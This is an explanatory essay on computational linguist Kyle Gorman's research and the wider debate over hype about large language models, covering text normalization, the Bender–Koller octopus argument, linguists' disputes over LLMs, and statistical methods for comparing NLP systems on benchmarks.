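# Kyle Gorman's criticism of hype about large language models

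## Who is Kyle Gorman, and what is the Wellformedness blog?

Kyle Gorman is a computational linguist who teaches at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY), works as a software engineer at Google Research and writes the blog Wellformedness. Computational linguistics includes both explaining human language and teaching computers to read and write it. Gorman does both, and has published on the sound patterns of Latin and on the software that Google's products use to read text aloud.

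The engineering half of the field is called natural language processing (NLP), and large language models (LLMs) now dominate it. An LLM is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Hype about LLMs means public claims about their abilities that go beyond the evidence offered. To judge whether a claim is hype, a reader needs some idea of how these systems work and how researchers score them. Gorman's research, most of it on older and smaller systems, is a good introduction to both.

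Gorman is an associate professor of linguistics and directs CUNY's master's program in computational linguistics, according to *User:Kylebgorman*, his profile on a wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society. He is also president and cofounder of the society's special interest group on writing systems. He received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2013 and then worked at the Center for Spoken Language Understanding at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland. He moved to Google in 2015, according to *Kyle Gorman*, his author page on the publisher O'Reilly's site.

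The blog is named after a term in linguistics. A word or sentence is well-formed if speakers of a language accept it as a possible part of that language. Gorman keeps teaching materials on a site of the same name. The blog's posts were unavailable, so its starting date, its usual subjects, and the titles and dates of any posts on AI are unconfirmed. The views attributed to Gorman below therefore come from his published research.

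Google builds and sells LLMs, so Gorman works inside the industry while publishing papers that criticize how NLP researchers decide that one system is better than another. In a conference biography, he lists statistical methods for comparing models among his research topics, along with Latin, text normalization and aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage).

### What speakers know about possible words

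Gorman's dissertation, *Generative Phonotactics* (2013), concerns phonotactics, the knowledge speakers have of which sound sequences their language allows. *Theories of phonotactics*, his outline of a summer-school class, uses an example that goes back to the linguist Morris Halle. Without being taught to, English speakers accept *blick* as a possible English word, although it isn't one, and reject *mgla*, which is a Russian word meaning "darkness".

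One possible explanation is that speakers have learned how often each sequence of sounds occurs in the words they know, and judge a new word by how probable that makes it. Experiments seem to support this. When researchers ask people to rate made-up words on a scale, many words get middling ratings, as one would expect if acceptability came in degrees.

Gorman thought this was a bad inference because, he argued, people who are given a scale will use the middle of it whether or not the property they are rating comes in degrees. He then built a deliberately simple model that only sorts words into allowed and disallowed, and found that it predicted English speakers' judgements as accurately as the best graded models of the time. Once he controlled for this yes-or-no distinction, the graded models' scores were largely uncorrelated with what speakers accepted.

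Gorman also drew evidence from Turkish, where some vowel patterns are full of exceptions but speakers' judgements of invented words still follow them. Other patterns hold reliably across the vocabulary, yet speakers may not learn them. Gorman attributed the difference to whether the pattern came from an alternation, a regular change in a sound according to its neighbours. The English plural ending, for example, sounds like *s* in *cats* and *z* in *dogs*. He also re-examined the constraints that earlier linguists had proposed to explain why certain consonant clusters never occur in the middle of English words, and found these constraints statistically unsound. English has a limited stock of words, so some clusters are missing by accident.

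The dissertation is about people, so it isn't an early argument against LLMs. Even if people do not learn sound patterns by tallying frequencies, a machine that does so might still write very well. In it, Gorman compared an elaborate statistical model with a crude one before giving the added complexity any credit, and he asked whether an apparent pattern could be chance. He later asked much the same questions about NLP software.

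A smaller example from Gorman's linguistics is relevant to the later discussion of tests. People usually find it easy to extend the patterns of their language to new words. Children do this in the "wug test", where an experimenter shows a child an imaginary creature, calls it a *wug*, and waits for the child to supply the plural. *When Nobody Wins* (Gorman and Yang 2017) discusses cases where this ability fails. English speakers accept *forgone* as the participle of *forgo*, but they reject both *forwent* and *forgoed* as its past tense. The right answer to "what is the past tense of *forgo*?" is that there isn't one, and an answer key with one word per blank can't include that answer.

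### Hand-written rules and neural networks

Much of Gorman's work at Google concerns text normalization, the step in which a speech program turns written symbols into words it can pronounce. This is difficult because the right pronunciation can depend on context. An abstract on his Google Research page, *Kyle Gorman*, gives the example of "123", which a reader pronounces "one hundred twenty three" before "pages" but "one twenty three" before "King Ave".

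The traditional tool for the job is a finite-state grammar, a set of rules that a program applies by reading its input one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states and producing output as it goes. Given the input "3cm", the program reads "3", moves from the starting state to a second state and produces "three". It then reads "cm", moves to a final state and produces "centimeters". It cannot turn "cm" into "kilometers" unless the linguist who wrote the rules included one that does so.

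Gorman is the principal author of Pynini, an open-source Python library for writing such grammars. A user might write a rule that replaces one string with another wherever the first appears between two particular neighbours, and Pynini compiles the rule into a network of states and transitions. The transitions can carry weights, and where several outputs are possible, the program takes the path with the lowest total weight.

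A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nobody writes rules for the network. Its parameters start out more or less random, and a training program adjusts them. The program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with other examples until the errors stop shrinking. An engineer who finds a mistake in a grammar can look for the rule responsible and rewrite it, but a network's mistake usually can't be traced to a single parameter. The common remedy is more training on better examples.

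In *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization* (2016), Gorman and his Google colleague Richard Sproat compared the two approaches by training a system of each kind to read numbers aloud. Both systems were nearly perfect, but the finite-state one needed several orders of magnitude less training data. This matters a good deal for languages with little data.

A larger study from 2019, *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, found the networks very accurate overall, but occasionally one would read "3cm" as "three kilometers". Gorman and his co-authors considered these rare errors a major issue for a speech product. The listener hears a fluent sentence with a wrong measurement in it. They constrained the network with a finite-state grammar that ruled out the "silly" readings, and found that a program could learn most of that grammar from data.

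So Gorman does not oppose machine learning. In another project, on words such as *bass* that have one spelling and two pronunciations, he and two colleagues found that systems combining rules with machine learning were significantly more accurate than either method alone, and Google deployed the two best for all its American English text-to-speech. All of this work dates from the 2010s, and the networks were tiny by present standards, so we can infer almost nothing about a current LLM from their error rates. But the "3cm" case still shows that a system can have an excellent average score while making a few errors that no competent person would make.

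### How a large language model works

Gorman has also studied language models that predate LLMs. For *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), he and four co-authors trained models on translations of the Bible into 69 languages from 13 families to see which languages were harder to predict. Earlier work from the group had pointed to rich systems of word endings as the likely cause of difficulty. They reported in the abstract that this finding did not hold when they tested more languages. Much simpler statistics of the data explained the differences.

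An LLM applies the same idea of prediction on an enormous scale. Its developer collects text from the web, books, computer code and other sources, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error, or loss, is

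loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

If the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it gave the token a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens. Nobody labels anything by hand at this stage, because the text already contains the right answers.

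The resulting system continues text, but it is not yet a useful assistant. Given a question, it might well continue with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, then reward responses that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. When someone uses the finished system, the program feeds their text into the network, picks a next token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. Many current systems also generate long working before they answer, and can run other software along the way, such as a search engine or a program they have just written.

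*Theories of grammar and language acquisition*, a chapter in an open linguistics textbook, describes an LLM as calculating which words are likely to appear. It concludes that LLMs are bad at extending patterns to new forms, citing ChatGPT's failure on a wug test with the invented noun *mee*. The chapter comes close to the easy mistake of assuming that a system that predicts the next word can only repeat what it has read.

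Later evidence counts against that conclusion. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave LLMs passages in which random nonsense strings replaced most or all of the content words. A model recovered "He dragged a spare chair" from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Because *zawk* isn't a real word, the model couldn't recall its definition and had to rely on the remaining cues, such as word order, endings and small words like *he* and *a*. These systems do produce text by prediction, but we can't infer from that alone what they can do.

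Researchers disagree about what linguists should make of large language models. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) observe that the models write fluent, grammatical text, and argue that linguists can learn from them without giving up linguistic theory. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article in 2026 with about forty pages of commentary by other researchers.

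### Benchmarks, training data and test data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or examples on which researchers score systems and compare them. Some benchmarks are exams written for people. In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that GPT-4 had scored better than roughly 88% of human candidates on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model before it had beaten about 40%. These figures supported a striking claim about exam performance, but they did not by themselves show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Anyone who said it could on the strength of the LSAT alone was hyping it, in the sense used above.

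Older NLP benchmarks are usually collections of text that people have labelled by hand. For example, researchers build a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, by training it on a few tens of thousands of labelled sentences. If they scored it on the same sentences, a program that had only memorized them and their labels would get 100% but be useless on new text. So they split the collection beforehand, train the program on one part and test it on another. They often set aside a third part for trying out settings, because repeatedly adjusting a program to raise its test score also fits it to the test, though more slowly.

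Most papers on a given dataset divide it the same way, using the standard split, which makes their scores easy to compare. But the data could be divided in a vast number of other ways, and a random split might reverse the ranking of two closely matched taggers. Gorman has argued in print against comparing systems on the standard split alone.

Training and test data are harder to keep separate with LLMs. LLM benchmarks often contain only test questions, because the model has already been trained on other text, which may include much of the public web. If the questions and answers were online before the developer collected that text, the model may have been trained on them, and it is then unknown how much of a high score comes from memorization rather than ability. Developers try to filter out such material, and some testers keep their questions private or write new ones for each round. Researchers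 testing a tagger can check for overlap themselves because they have both the training and test data, but for most commercial LLMs only the developer has the training text needed to do this.

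## What do the posts object to, and what do other researchers answer?

A company or researcher can hype an LLM with a single word, by writing that it "understands" a question or is "intelligent". Readers then credit the system with much more than any test has measured. Computational linguists have objected to both words for years. The objections below come from critics other than Gorman, and no researcher appears to have published a reply to any of his posts on AI.

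### The argument from form and meaning

The best-known argument against saying that LLMs understand language comes from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they complained that the success of language models had led researchers and journalists to say that these models understand language. One of their examples came from the Google team behind BERT, an early language model, which described training "a model that understands sentence relationships".

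Bender and Koller use "form" to mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with what a speaker intends to communicate by it. The intent can concern something outside language, as when someone says "it's cold in here" because they want a window shut. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A language model's training text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning in this sense, however much text its developers collect.

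They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B has said that sort of thing before. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

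Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got nothing useful back. Current chatbots answer it sensibly. A defender of the argument can reply that the web is full of advice about bears, so a model can imitate that advice without knowing what a bear is. That is a fair reply, but the octopus story was persuasive because the octopus's failure to answer the message exposed its lack of understanding. If a system with enough training text never fails in a way that exposes it, then the claim that it doesn't understand no longer predicts any mistake and is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on the system.

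I think that is the crux of the dispute over "understanding".

 Bender and Koller take understanding to be more than good behaviour, while most of their opponents would judge it by behaviour alone.

The argument also has a weak step. People wrote the training documents to say things about the world, and the patterns in them depend partly on how the world is, even though no document lists its author's intents. The nonsense-word experiment by Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas is evidence that form carries more information about meaning than the octopus story suggests, but it can't show whether a system that recovers the right words also understands what they are about.

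The argument also does not strictly apply to many current systems. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, and allowed that other kinds of data might teach some meaning. Developers now train many models on both text and images. They also reward models for writing code that passes its tests, which depends on what the code does as well as its form.

Researchers no longer much dispute that large language models can write grammatically. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) compares how successive models continued the phrase "The meaning of life is". An early one produced "In the show's agreement unanimously resurfaced." GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote answers that could pass for a person's. Bender and Koller were therefore writing when the best-known models produced grammatical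 sentences that were often nonsense, and it was easier then to believe that no amount of training text would fix this.

### Using language and drawing trees

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks researchers should admit that the models can use language. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) argues against two groups of sceptics. The first is Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote in 2025 that LLMs "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". They call such systems "stochastic parrots", meaning that the systems string words together by probability. The second is linguists who judge LLMs by how well they conform to generative grammar, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded.

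In a short reply to Bender and Hanna, Lupyan asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are "credulous dolts" who can't tell competent language from parroting. This is a weak argument, because people in the 1960s confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own sentences back into questions. A product's popularity shows that people find it useful, but not that it understands them.

Lupyan is more convincing on what should count as knowing a language. Murphy and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to draw a syntactic tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases, for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". When it failed, they concluded that it lacked "fundamental principles of linguistic structure". Lupyan calls this absurd, because his five-year-old speaks very well and can't draw a tree either. The sentence is also an odd one to be strict about, because it is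 ungrammatical, with three subjects and only two verbs, and people often fail to notice.

Lupyan thinks that use is what counts. He cites work in which GPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences were grammatical by the usual norms. He also describes an informal experiment on Chomsky's observation that a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless. People and GPT-5 each tried to write such sentences, and one result was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Human raters found the two sets about equally meaningless and were no better at identifying the author of one set than of the other.

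In Lupyan's preliminary tests, models trained only to predict the next word could write an implausible sentence, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write an ungrammatical or meaningless one on request. They seemed to gain this ability after further training on even a small set of instructions and responses, none of which involved judging grammar. Lupyan does not know why, or whether the ability helps a model to use language. The result still suggests that "it only predicts the next word" is a poor guide to what a finished assistant can do.

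The failure to draw trees didn't last, whether or not it mattered. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, revised in 2025 to cover newer systems), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes tested whether LLMs could do the work of a linguist. They gave four models 120 problems, 30 each on ambiguous sentences, recursion (a phrase inside another of the same kind), syntactic movement (where a word appears away from where a listener interprets it) and the sound rules of invented languages. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each part of each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

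One of the sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out." It can mean that Eliza wanted her plaster cast out or that she wanted some woman expelled. All four models said the sentence was ambiguous, but this shows very little because every sentence in that part of the test was ambiguous. The models' syntax trees revealed more. GPT-3.5 labelled "her cast" as a noun phrase in both trees, so it missed the reading in which "cast" is a verb. GPT-4's trees were too confused to interpret. OpenAI's o1, which writes out its working before it answers, got both readings substantially right, with some nonstandard labels.

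Beguš and colleagues report that o1 did far better than the other models across the tasks, though it was still often far from perfect. They suspect that its written reasoning made the difference, but they did not test this separately. They wrote all the test items themselves and kept them offline until the tests were over, so o1 could not have memorized the answers. It was presumably trained on many linguistics textbooks, but it had to apply their methods to new sentences, as linguistics students do.

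These results are stronger evidence against Murphy and colleagues' view than against Bender's. If a child can have language without being able to draw a tree, then drawing one doesn't prove that a machine has whatever Bender thinks is missing. But anyone who had offered the failed trees as evidence of a permanent limit was proved wrong by the version of o1 in the test, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

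### Are language models models of people?

Some linguists who accept that LLMs use language well still object to what their colleagues infer from this about human beings. The dispute was sharpest over the article by Futrell and Mahowald, who hold that language models can help answer basic questions about how language is structured and how people process and learn it. They reject two extreme positions. One is that the models don't really learn language and that we could learn nothing about people from them even if they did. The other is that the models' success makes linguistic theory unnecessary.

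Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, disputes Futrell and Mahowald's description of language models as "model systems", in roughly the sense that a fruit fly is one for a biologist studying heredity. His abstract appears with three others in *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026). He applies the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a thinking system: the problem it solves, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Resnik finds the description clearly untrue of the machinery, poorly motivated for the steps and problematic even for the problem. He thinks LLMs are good candidates as research tools, but that calling them cognitive models "unnecessarily feeds large language model hype".

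Resnik's objection would stand even if every claim about LLMs' abilities were true. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but nobody takes it for a theory of how people multiply. Better benchmark scores therefore can't resolve the objection.

Jeff Lidz and Katherine Howitt also argue that LLMs are worse than formal linguistic theory at explaining what human languages are like and how children acquire one. Beguš and colleagues note that an LLM trains on orders of magnitude more examples than any person will ever encounter, but gets none of the gesture or tone of voice that comes with speech. Lidz and Howitt also say that Futrell and Mahowald want the field to move away from formal generative theory because LLMs have succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with Futrell and Mahowald's abstract, which rejects the idea that the models make the study of linguistic theory and structure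 unnecessary.

Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips are closer to Futrell and Mahowald. They want to combine LLMs with psychologists' models of language processing, but argue that an LLM's probabilities alone can't explain how people predict upcoming words. Alayo Tripp objects on political grounds, accusing Futrell and Mahowald of "crackpot realism", which treats the concerns of a powerful elite as realism and ignores the wider human consequences.

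Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answered 25 commentaries on their work with a story in which Norm, a formal linguist, and Claudette, a computational language scientist, are enjoying a conversation when 25 friends turn up. "BBS" in the title is short for the journal's name.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) blames linguists' objections to LLMs on dogma. It argues that two thousand years of scholarship without a clear way to validate its claims left linguists unprepared for LLMs, and it proposes starting again from the work of Witold Mańczak, a Polish linguist who criticized abstract theories of language. The charge may be partly right, since a theorist whose framework implies that a machine can't learn language has a motive to doubt that one has. But that motive doesn't make an objection wrong, and readers can assess Resnik's without asking why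 he made it.

Resnik returned to the subject in a July 2026 keynote to the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he said the field was suffering a "success catastrophe", in which the commercial success of LLMs had led researchers to neglect older knowledge and to treat language as a way of getting information in and out of AI systems rather than as a subject in itself. He argued that the field used to correct its own fashions but can't easily do so now that everyone has converged on methods that need enormous resources.

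Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who helps to run the blog, was calmer. When a reader asked whether AI was a passing enthusiasm for linguistics or a game-changer, Liberman replied, "Why not both?" He said people had asked the same thing about statistical methods thirty or forty years ago, and about formal logic before that. Resnik's worry about resources counts against this comparison, because a linguist in 1990 could try out a rival method without a data center.

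### "Intelligence" and "AI"

People who object to the word "intelligence" often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the word is too vague to describe what a system does, and the second is that the systems lack some ability that intelligent people have.

The complaint about vagueness is much older than LLMs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott made fun of colleagues for what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer would name the main part of a program UNDERSTAND, and then find it easy to believe that the program understood things. McDermott advised naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. In his online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, says the field's current vocabulary shows that the lesson needs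 teaching again. "Attention", for example, refers to calculating a weighted average over the tokens in a text. Shalizi admits that his irritation comes partly from jealousy and fear.

The word "AI" is even vaguer. It covers chess programs, spam filters, image generators, and LLMs, and we learn little about the rest from a result about one of them. Bender has criticized the word itself. *Media*, a list of her writing and interviews for the public, includes a January 2026 article with Nanna Inie, "We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'". It also includes a March 2026 article in Italian with Hanna, whose headline translates as "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so". That headline, which the newspaper may have written, makes a claim about the system as well as the word.

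That claim is false if "imitation" means that an LLM can only rearrange what people have already worked out. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

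The usual doubts about benchmark scores don't apply here. The model can't have memorized the proof, because none existed before, and Lean checks only the logic, so fluent writing couldn't have helped. A critic could still say that the model recombined the large amount of mathematics it had read, but everyone else who tried to prove the result had done the same.

A critic can also defend the headline by defining intelligence to require consciousness, a body, or desires of its own. The proof is not evidence that an LLM has any of these. But under that definition, the headline is no longer a claim about what LLMs can do, so it gives no reason to doubt a company that says its model can solve hard math problems.

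The complaint about vagueness still applies after the proof. "AI has solved a famous problem" is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the assistant on their phone will get their taxes right. McDermott's test of renaming the system "G0034" helps to separate the two claims. "G0034 proved the Unique Games Conjecture" reports the achievement as well as the original headline, while "G0034 understands your customers" gives a buyer no reason to pay for it.

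## What evidence does Gorman ask for before one system is called better than another?

NLP researchers usually justify a new system by showing that it scores higher on a benchmark than older ones did. In his papers on evaluation, Gorman asks for more evidence. The systems he tested are small by current standards, which made his experiments possible because a researcher can retrain small systems dozens of times and check whether the same one keeps scoring highest.

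### Re-running the taggers

In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) chose nine part-of-speech taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best accuracy of its day. Three wouldn't compile or run properly. They tested the other six on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank, about 1.2 million words and punctuation marks that annotators had labelled. They also used OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with new labels.

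On the standard split, the six taggers ranked in the order their developers had reported. TnT, from 2000, labelled 96.46% of the test words correctly, and Flair, from 2018, labelled 97.74%. Taggers next to each other in the ranking often differed by about a tenth of a percentage point.

In an invented example, tagger A gets 97.2% of a 50,000-word test set right and tagger B gets 97.3%, so B leads by 50 words. McNemar's test, which Gorman and Bedrick used, counts only the words that exactly one tagger gets right. It ignores the rest of the test set, where the taggers are both right or both wrong. Suppose B alone is right on 250 words and A alone on 200. If the taggers were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time, and researchers conventionally call anything under 5% significant. If the taggers disagreed more often, with B alone right on 525 words and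 A alone on 475, the lead would still be 50 words, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time, so the result would not be significant.

Even a statistically significant lead can depend on which articles the standard split puts in the test set. In the Penn Treebank, the word *asbestos* occurs fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the standard test set. If that article had been in the test set instead, a tagger that mislabels *asbestos* could have lost fifteen words of its lead. Gorman and Bedrick also suspected that researchers had unconsciously fitted their taggers to the standard split over the years. Papers that don't beat the record rarely get published, so lucky results are probably overrepresented.

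They therefore drew twenty random splits of each collection and retrained all six taggers on every one. They also used a stricter threshold for significance, because running many tests produces a few "significant" differences by luck. Most of the rankings held up. Flair beat the runner-up, NLP4J, on all twenty splits of both collections. But the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS was less reliable. It had won by 0.13 points, or about 170 words, on the standard Penn Treebank split, but it was significantly better on only one of the twenty random splits of that collection and on none of the OntoNotes splits.

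The size of the original lead did not predict this. NLP4J beat the Stanford tagger by only 0.07 points on the standard split, but that ranking held on 19 of the 20 random splits.

The Stanford tagger probably was very slightly better than LAPOS on the Penn Treebank, despite its failure under the stricter threshold. It was behind on only two of the splits, and a stricter threshold makes small, real improvements harder to detect. On OntoNotes, however, which is largely the same newspaper text with different labels, it was behind on fourteen of the twenty splits. Its small lead on the Penn Treebank therefore isn't a good reason to switch taggers.

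Gorman and Bedrick recommended that anyone trying to set a new record add random splits to the usual test. This takes a lot of computing power for neural networks, as retraining Flair so many times already did in 2019. According to Gorman's publication list, the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

They also read the sentences the taggers disagreed on most. Many were headlines, such as "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", where the capital letters led TnT to label the first three words as proper nouns. Flair labelled the whole headline correctly. A hypothetical tagger that was right whenever any of the six was right would have beaten Flair by 1.16 points, nearly as much as the field had gained in two decades. So the taggers had different weaknesses, which a ranking by accuracy doesn't show.

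### How likely is the better system to be better?

A significance test can't show that two systems are equally good, because a test that is too small can miss a real difference. With enough data, even a trivial difference will be significant. In *Is the Best Better?*, Szymański and Gorman (2020) proposed a method that avoids both problems and tried it on the same six taggers.

They began with cross-validation, which means cutting a collection into ten equal parts and testing a tagger on each part in turn after training it on other parts. They did this twenty times with new random cuts, which gave 200 scores for each tagger on each collection. For every pair of taggers, they subtracted one set of scores from the other to get 200 differences.

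Next, they decided what difference in accuracy would be too small to matter. They set this zone of practical equivalence at about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 210 words in a Penn Treebank test set.

They then fitted a statistical model with two levels:

difference in one run = average difference on that collection + noise

average difference on a collection = overall average + variation between collections

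The model accounts for the 200 runs not being independent, since their training data overlap. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of possible values for the unknown quantities and uses the data to estimate how plausible each combination of values is. Szymański and Gorman drew 50,000 combinations, with more plausible ones drawn more often. For each, they calculated whether the most likely result on a new collection was a win for the first tagger, a win for the second or practical equivalence. The reported probability of each result is the share of draws in which it was the most likely.

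The table compares their results with the earlier counts from random splits. Each row lists two taggers that are next to each other in the published ranking, with the lower-ranked one first.

| Taggers | Random splits where the second was significantly better (Penn Treebank / OntoNotes, out of 20) | First better | Practically equal | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 20 / 20 | 16.8% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
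| Collins, LAPOS | 20 / 7 | 11.6% | 61.7% | 26.7% |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 1 / 0 | 9.9% | 82.2% | 7.9% |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 19 / 20 | 20.6% | 12.2% | 67.2% |
| NLP4J, Flair | 20 / 20 | 15.0% | 5.5% | 79.5% |

With this method, a researcher can conclude that LAPOS and the Stanford tagger are probably equivalent, which is much more useful to someone choosing between them than hearing that no significant difference was found. The result also depends on what the researcher measures. On words that hadn't appeared in the training data, the Stanford tagger had a 77% chance of being better than LAPOS, so a user with a lot of unfamiliar vocabulary might reasonably choose it.

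The exact percentages are less trustworthy because the model uses only two collections to estimate how much results vary from one collection to another, and those two share most of their text. This is probably why it gives TnT a 16% chance of beating Flair, even though Flair made about a third fewer errors on the standard split. Szymański and Gorman state that their estimates are valid only if the collections are representative of the wider population of data.

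They also had doubts about their own zone of equivalence, which they had matched to the margins of error in the 2019 paper. They recommended basing the zone on how much human annotators disagree or how many errors the product using the tagger can tolerate.

### The case against random splits

A random split draws the training and test sentences from the same collection of text. That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but people use taggers to label text from outside that collection. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits therefore make systems look better than they are.

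Søgaard and colleagues compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples for seven tasks. The new samples were meant to be text that any user would expect the system to handle, such as tweets from the next day or articles from a different news organization. To make the tasks comparable, they generally reported the share of a random guesser's errors that a system avoided. A tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal avoided 96.2% of those errors on random splits but 92.7% on news from Xinhua, the Chinese state agency, so the share that remained nearly doubled. On a task of detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, the figure fell from 81% to 45% when the sentences came from a different collection of books.

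Random splits gave scores that were too high on all seven tasks. Scores fell even when the new sample came from the same source at a later date. For sorting news headlines by subject, the score fell from 68% to 62%. The drops therefore can't all be explained by testing on a different kind of text, such as a different collection of books.

Gorman and Bedrick could accept all of this, because they wanted random splits for ranking systems, not for predicting how well the systems would do in use. If every system's score is inflated by the same amount, the ranking is still right. But one result from Søgaard and colleagues contradicts this defence. They removed a tagger's component for choosing the labels of a whole sentence together instead of one at a time. The tagger's score fell from 96.2% to 95.2% on random splits but rose from 92.7% to 93.0% on the Xinhua articles. Someone who relied on random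 splits would have picked the worse version for Xinhua.

That counterexample is real but weak, because it comes from one pair of taggers on one new sample, and Gorman and Bedrick argued that a ranking on one test set may not last. Søgaard and colleagues also acknowledged that differences between annotators could explain the tagging results, though not the results on the other tasks.

They preferred using several independent test sets. Where collecting these isn't feasible, they suggested deliberately biasing the split, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even then, scores on the long sentences overestimated performance on the new samples for five of the seven tasks.

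The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Random splits can show whether a tagger's lead depends on how the data happened to be divided, and new samples can show whether the lead will hold on next year's news. Søgaard seems to have come to a similar view. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the test. The review also covers a later contribution to the exchange, *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021), which recommends keeping the data for tuning a system separate from the data for comparing it with others during development.

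### Errors that an average hides

All these methods count every error equally, which is reasonable for a tagger but dangerous for a program that reads text aloud. In *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, the study with the "three kilometers" error, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) divided mistakes into those a listener can recover from and those a listener can't. A listener who hears "forty five kilometer" for "45 km" still gets the message, but one who hears "thirty five kilometers" has no reason to doubt it.

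Their best English network read 99.84% of the tokens in Wikipedia text correctly, but most of those tokens were ordinary words that needed no conversion. On the numbers, dates and other items that did, it scored 98.3%. They then tested it on text from a later version of Wikipedia. Google's older software, which prepared the data, had begun to treat expressions like "5 kilograms" as one unit rather than two, and the network's training data contained few of these. Its accuracy on measurements fell from 97.2% to 73.3%. Its overall accuracy was still 99.17%, so a reader who saw only that figure would not have known that it misread more than a quarter of the measurements.

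The finite-state grammar that constrained the network was a "covering grammar", which lists the acceptable readings of an expression without choosing between them. For "123", it might allow "one two three" and "one twenty three". As the network writes its output word by word, the grammar blocks any word that would lead to a reading outside the list. The network uses the surrounding sentence to choose among the allowed readings.

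With the grammar, accuracy on measurements rose to 88.5%. Among the measurements that the two versions read differently, the network alone made 453 errors and the constrained network made 75. Many of the 75 were harmless, such as "forty five minute" for "45 minutes", which the network alone had read as "forty five millimeters". Only one, "four grams" for "4 kg", was unrecoverable, and it came from a mistake in the grammar. Yet overall accuracy rose only from 99.17% to 99.22%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have seen little benefit from the grammar.

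A system with a lower average error rate can also be the worse choice. On hand-checked text, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the constrained network made errors on 0.28% of tokens and Kestrel, Google's mostly hand-written system, on 0.67%. But the network still occasionally read the Roman numeral "II" as "the third", and in rare cases read "but" as "Sunday". Kestrel never made errors of that kind. Given this evidence, a company that makes an audiobook app could reasonably prefer the network, while one that reads out driving directions could reasonably keep Kestrel.

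### Who got more tuning?

A comparison can also go wrong before the test if researchers tune their new system carefully but leave the old one on settings from earlier papers. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the size of the network and how much its parameters change at each training step.

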